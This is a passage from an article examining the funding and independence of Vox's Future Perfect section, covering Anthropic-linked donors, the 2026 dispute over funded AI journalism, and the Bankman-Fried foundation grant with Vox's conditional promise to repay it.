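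The exit-agreement reports are also ambiguous. They are strong evidence against the idea that a deal with OpenAI would soften Vox's coverage, because Vox presumably published them while its parent company was negotiating with OpenAI. But they hurt Anthropic's main rival, so they aren't evidence against a bias towards Anthropic. The documents were real and OpenAI changed its policy, which helps defend the reports against that suspicion. A fairer test would compare how Vox treated similar conduct at the two companies over many articles. Nobody appears to have published one.

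### The writers and the owner

Two of the section's best-known writers have left since 2025. Piper joined another publication, *The Argument*, and Matthews went to Coefficient Giving. The section had said in 2019 that it would probably refuse Coefficient Giving's money. The grant-maker's main funder is Moskovitz, so its wealth comes partly from an early investment in Anthropic.

Matthews's later job at Coefficient Giving is poor evidence that he had covered it kindly in the hope of being hired, though readers of his older articles might now wonder about that. He was an effective altruist long before he was hired, and his sceptical 2015 article was hardly an attempt to please the movement's funders. His career does show that Future Perfect has links other than money to the people it covers. He had known some of Anthropic's staff for years from effective altruism conferences, a connection that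 a list of donors would not reveal.

Vox has a new owner, Lupa Systems, the investment company of James Murdoch. In July 2026, the guidelines on Vox's site still described Vox as part of Vox Media and bound it to Vox Media's code of ethics. Lupa could keep those rules or write its own, and its choice will partly determine how far readers can rely on Vox's promises about donors.

### The 2026 dispute over funded AI journalism

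In September 2026, critics of Anthropic argued that its investors were paying for much of the public alarm about AI. Bass made this argument about Good Ventures and the groups it supports, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. According to this argument, a rise in Anthropic's share price gives those groups more money to warn about AI, and their warnings increase demand for regulation that suits Anthropic. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar case in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

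Bass does not mention Future Perfect, and the argument only partly fits it. BEMC, like Good Ventures, has a funder who invested early in Anthropic. But McClave also has a career in trading, and his foundation's largest known grant, of $4 million, went to GiveWell, which has nothing to do with AI. Future Perfect would be in trouble if BEMC withdrew, but it is one section of Vox, a general news site that earns money from advertising and members and would not close.

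Vox responds to such charges by saying that funding supports its work without dictating it, and that disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. That addresses the accusation that donors give orders, but some effective altruists have raised a more careful objection. They argue that organisations that depend on Anthropic's investors become less able to reach conclusions that would hurt a funder, even when everyone involved is honest. Vox cannot fully answer this by pointing to critical articles it has published, because the worry is about the ones it might hesitate to publish. Future Perfect is more exposed to this objection than most of Vox because its writers are free from page-view targets only as long as donors keep paying.

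Critics have also accused Vox of the opposite bias. In December 2025 Vox announced a section on economic growth, funded entirely by the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire former energy trader. Radio Free's *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical aligns with Silicon Valley* (2025) called Arnold an AI booster with his own reasons to want faster approval of energy projects. Both complaints could be valid, since each section could favor its own donor, and a reader who saw only one section would not benefit from any balance between them.

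## What became of the Bankman-Fried foundation's grant?

In August 2022, the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, awarded Future Perfect $200,000. Three months later his company went bankrupt, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Vox said it would hand over what was left of the grant if someone created a restitution fund. There is no public record that Vox has paid anything back.

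### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried embraced effective altruism when he was young. As a student he reportedly planned to work on animal welfare, until the philosopher William MacAskill told him he might do more good by earning a fortune in finance and giving it away. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in 2019. Investors later valued FTX at $32 billion.

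An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits ready for them to withdraw, but FTX let Alameda trade with them. Vox's own guide to the affair, Stewart's *FTX’s implosion and SBF’s arrest, explained*, describes how the scheme collapsed. On 2 November 2022 a news site revealed that much of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was in FTT, FTX's own token. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its FTT. The token's price plunged, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Binance agreed to a rescue but withdrew after looking at the books. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned.

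Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried a month later. He received a 25-year sentence for fraud, which a federal appeals court upheld in June 2026 (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026). The court also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). He had applied for a presidential pardon that same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

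Bankman-Fried gave money through several organisations, and the two main ones are easy to confuse. The FTX Future Fund, part of the company's philanthropic arm, opened in February 2022 and had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022). Its staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that Bankman-Fried ran with his brother Gabe, supported several news organisations and made the grant to Vox.

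### The terms of the grant

The grant was for a reporting project in 2023. The Daily Wire's *Left-Of-Center Media Accepted Millions From Democrat Donor*, a hostile account from a conservative site, quoted the project's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress". Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022) described it as climate change, global poverty and other challenges for society. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither mentions AI. Vox owned whatever it produced and kept its editorial independence.

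Vox probably received the full $200,000. Most accounts say that the foundation "awarded" the money, which could mean only that it promised to pay. But the Anchorage Daily News reported that Vox received it in August, and Vox later spoke of handing over "the balance", which makes sense only if it had already been paid. The foundation paid two non-profit newsrooms, ProPublica and the Intercept, in instalments, but those grants were worth millions and ran for years.

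In August, the month of the award, Dylan Matthews criticised FTX on Vox, writing that buying Super Bowl advertisements and *Vogue* spreads to draw ordinary people into cryptocurrency was "actually morally questionable". This is better evidence of Vox's independence than anything it published after FTX collapsed, when the foundation had no more money to offer.

Matthews also described Bankman-Fried as unusually close to the causes he funded. A couple of times, people from Bankman-Fried's charitable or political networks emailed Matthews pitches and copied Bankman-Fried. A journalist can ignore a pitch, but doing so is more awkward when a billionaire is copied. Matthews contrasted this with the Rockefeller and Ford foundations, where professional staff stand between the fortune and its recipients.

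### Piper's exchange with Bankman-Fried

On 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for a profile earlier that year, sent him a private message on Twitter. She did not expect an answer, because people under federal investigation rarely talk to reporters. He replied at length, and on 16 November Vox published the exchange as *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*.

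Bankman-Fried told Piper that regulators "make everything worse" and that each of his decisions had seemed fine until he added them up. He also agreed that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. The Daily Wire took this as an admission that his benevolence was a ruse. Readers discussing *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* on the EA Forum were less sure. Piper had been asking about moral limits, such as whether a person may do wrong for a good cause, so he may have meant that he only pretended to accept those limits. If so, he could still have believed in doing the most good, which would be more uncomfortable for effective altruists.

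Bankman-Fried then complained that a friend had published messages he had not meant to be public. Piper denied on Twitter that they were friends. On the forum she said that she had emailed him from her Vox account to tell him she was writing about the conversation, and that he had answered without objecting. Several commenters still thought she should have asked his permission, since he would obviously have refused. Piper conceded that she had been less careful with him than with most people, but argued that she had a duty to seek answers when $10 billion was missing and that it was "not my job to protect EA".

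Her defence is convincing on the main point, since Bankman-Fried had years of experience with reporters and was giving other interviews that week. The exchange is weaker evidence that Future Perfect would expose a donor, because by then he was bankrupt and other news organisations also wanted to talk to him. One commenter thought Future Perfect would have looked far worse if it had withheld a funder's messages.

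Piper's article probably mentioned the grant. The Daily Wire, which had no reason to favor Vox, reported that Vox had disclosed the connection in its coverage of FTX. On the day Piper's article came out, Vox added a note about the grant to Stewart's guide, which also said that the project was on pause. The note did not give the amount, which Matthews reported in December.

On 11 November, The Intercept ran an article that discussed Bankman-Fried's political spending but did not mention that his foundation had given the publication $500,000. The Intercept later called the omission a mistake and added notes to its articles about him.

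### Matthews's defence and Defector's criticism

On 12 December, the day Bankman-Fried was arrested, Vox published Matthews's essay *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*. He blamed the movement's culture, which he called immature and too ready to let philosophers' thought experiments guide real decisions. Given what had since come out, he also wished Vox had not taken the grant. He wrote that the money "didn't actually help our reporting at all" and had put the section's reputation at risk.

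But he did not regret the decision, given what Vox knew at the time. Employment in American newsrooms had fallen by 26 per cent between 2008 and 2020, and neither advertising nor subscriptions had filled the gap. He also argued that there had been little reason to think the money was ill-gotten.

Others disagreed about how much a newsroom should have known. Richard Tofel, a veteran media executive, told the *Washington Post* that nobody seemed to doubt Bankman-Fried's wealth. Chris Roush, dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, thought news organisations should have looked harder, given how volatile and opaque the cryptocurrency business was. Vox probably could not have found the fraud, since SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan missed it despite having far more at stake as investors in FTX.

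The risk to Vox's reputation was easier to foresee. Matthews, the section's lead writer, considered cryptocurrency "a kind of royal scam" with hardly any use beyond buying drugs. His defence explains why Vox did not suspect theft, but not why it took money from a business he already thought was bad for the public. On that point, he argued that the purpose of the money matters too, and that Bankman-Fried's foundations were paying for worthwhile things.

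Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* called the essay an arrogant defence of effective altruism. It argued that such grants entrench a system in which journalists depend on the very rich, and that sooner or later one of the rich will turn out to be a thief. It wanted public funding for the media, democratic control of newsrooms and much more openness about money. It did not accuse Bankman-Fried of buying anyone's loyalty, and thought it hard to blame a struggling newsroom for taking money where it could. Bankman-Fried himself denied trying to buy influence when a *New York Times* columnist asked him about the grants on stage, according to Fox News' *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried denies he was trying to buy influence*.

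Matthews had already answered a similar complaint about billionaires in politics. He wrote that refusing their money is consistent but means accepting defeat on most causes that no corporation supports. His example was the Garland Fund, a banking heir's philanthropy that helped the civil rights organisation NAACP fight school segregation. He also acknowledged the scholar Megan Ming Francis's argument that the fund drew the NAACP away from its campaign against lynching, which mattered more to Black activists at the time.

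That example supports Defector's argument as much as Matthews's, because it suggests that a donor can do real good and still change what the recipient works on. That is close to Defector's worry about who decides what gets covered. But turning down $200,000 would not have made public funding more likely, and Vox would have had to find the money elsewhere or drop the project.

Defector's criticism of Vox's lack of openness is better supported. It asked Vox how much of the grant it had spent and on what, who was deciding what to do with the rest, how they would judge what "doing good" meant, and when they would decide. Vox did not reply before the article came out. It later said how much it had spent, but not on what.

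### A conditional promise

In November Vox had declined to tell the Daily Wire whether it would return the money. In his essay Matthews said colleagues were still discussing the best way to do good with it. He argued that giving it back was complicated, partly because nobody could be sure it would reach the victims.

A week later, on 19 December, Vox said it had spent $14,000 of the grant before the news of the bankruptcy and that the project remained on hold. "If and when a restitution fund is created," a spokesperson said, Future Perfect "intends to turn over the balance to that fund." If Vox had received the whole grant, the balance was $186,000, or 93 per cent of the grant.

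Several outlets made repayment sound more definite than it was. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* reported a plan to repay in its headline and mentioned the condition further down. It also misreported the statement, writing that Vox had "suspended" the $14,000 rather than spent it. The Fine Print (2022) wrote that Vox would give back the full $200,000 as soon as it worked out where to send it.

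On the day of Vox's statement, the bankrupt FTX companies, then under new management, announced a way for recipients to return money voluntarily. Eyewitness News' *FTX debtors want donations back, SBF to be arraigned next week* reports that the companies said the money would go to customers and creditors, and threatened to sue recipients who kept it. They also warned that giving an equal sum to charity would not cancel their claim. This undercut the idea that Vox could settle the matter by finding a better use for the money.

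Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Debtors Send Messages to Recipients of “Avoidable” Donations* reported that in February 2023 the companies sent confidential letters to politicians and other recipients, asking for repayment by the end of the month. It is not known whether Vox received one.

Whether Vox's condition has been met depends on what it meant by a restitution fund. It may have meant a fund that prosecutors or a court would create for victims of the crime, rather than a bankrupt company's account. But the FTX estate was collecting money for the people who had lost it, and most readers would have understood Vox to be waiting for that.

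### Did Vox pay?

A copy of Vox's donor page posted in February 2025 still included the conditional promise, more than two years after Vox made it. Neither Vox nor the FTX estate appears to have announced a repayment since. Vox could have repaid the money without announcing it, because the estate wrote to recipients in confidence and a private company like Vox Media has no general duty to publish a settlement of this size. But if Vox had paid by early 2025, it would have had an obvious reason to update the page.

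ProPublica was more open about its grant from the same foundation. It had received the first $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. On 20 December 2022, the day after Vox's statement, it promised to return all of the money. It moved the funds into a separate account and notified FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). ProPublica (2022) later updated its announcement of the grant to say that it had reached an agreement with the FTX companies in November 2023 to return the funds.

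ProPublica promised to pay the full sum it had received, while Vox offered only what it had not spent. ProPublica also had to wait to learn who should receive the money, but it committed to paying before it knew, and it publicly reported the outcome.

Even so, ProPublica took eleven months to reach its agreement, and grantees had good reason not to rush. *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, an EA Forum post from December 2022, advised them to hire a bankruptcy lawyer and get a written release from further claims before returning any money, because without a release they might have to pay twice. That risk could explain a delay of a year or so at Vox, but it doesn't explain well why Vox's promise was still conditional in 2025.

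By then the estate may have lost the power to force repayment. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, written by someone with about $6,000 left from a $33,000 FTX grant, concludes that the legal obligation to return the money expired in 2024. It argues that keeping stolen money is still wrong, and favours sending it to the estate or giving it away.

The estate continued to accept refunds after that. *Dem Super PACs Refund FTX Money Under DOJ Pressure* (Shaw, 2025) reports that two Democratic-aligned political groups returned more than $4.4 million in February 2025 under pressure from federal prosecutors. Matthews's doubt about whether returned money would reach the victims is also harder to sustain now. In March 2026 the FTX Recovery Trust (2026), which pays the estate's creditors, announced its fourth round of payments, worth about $2.2 billion.
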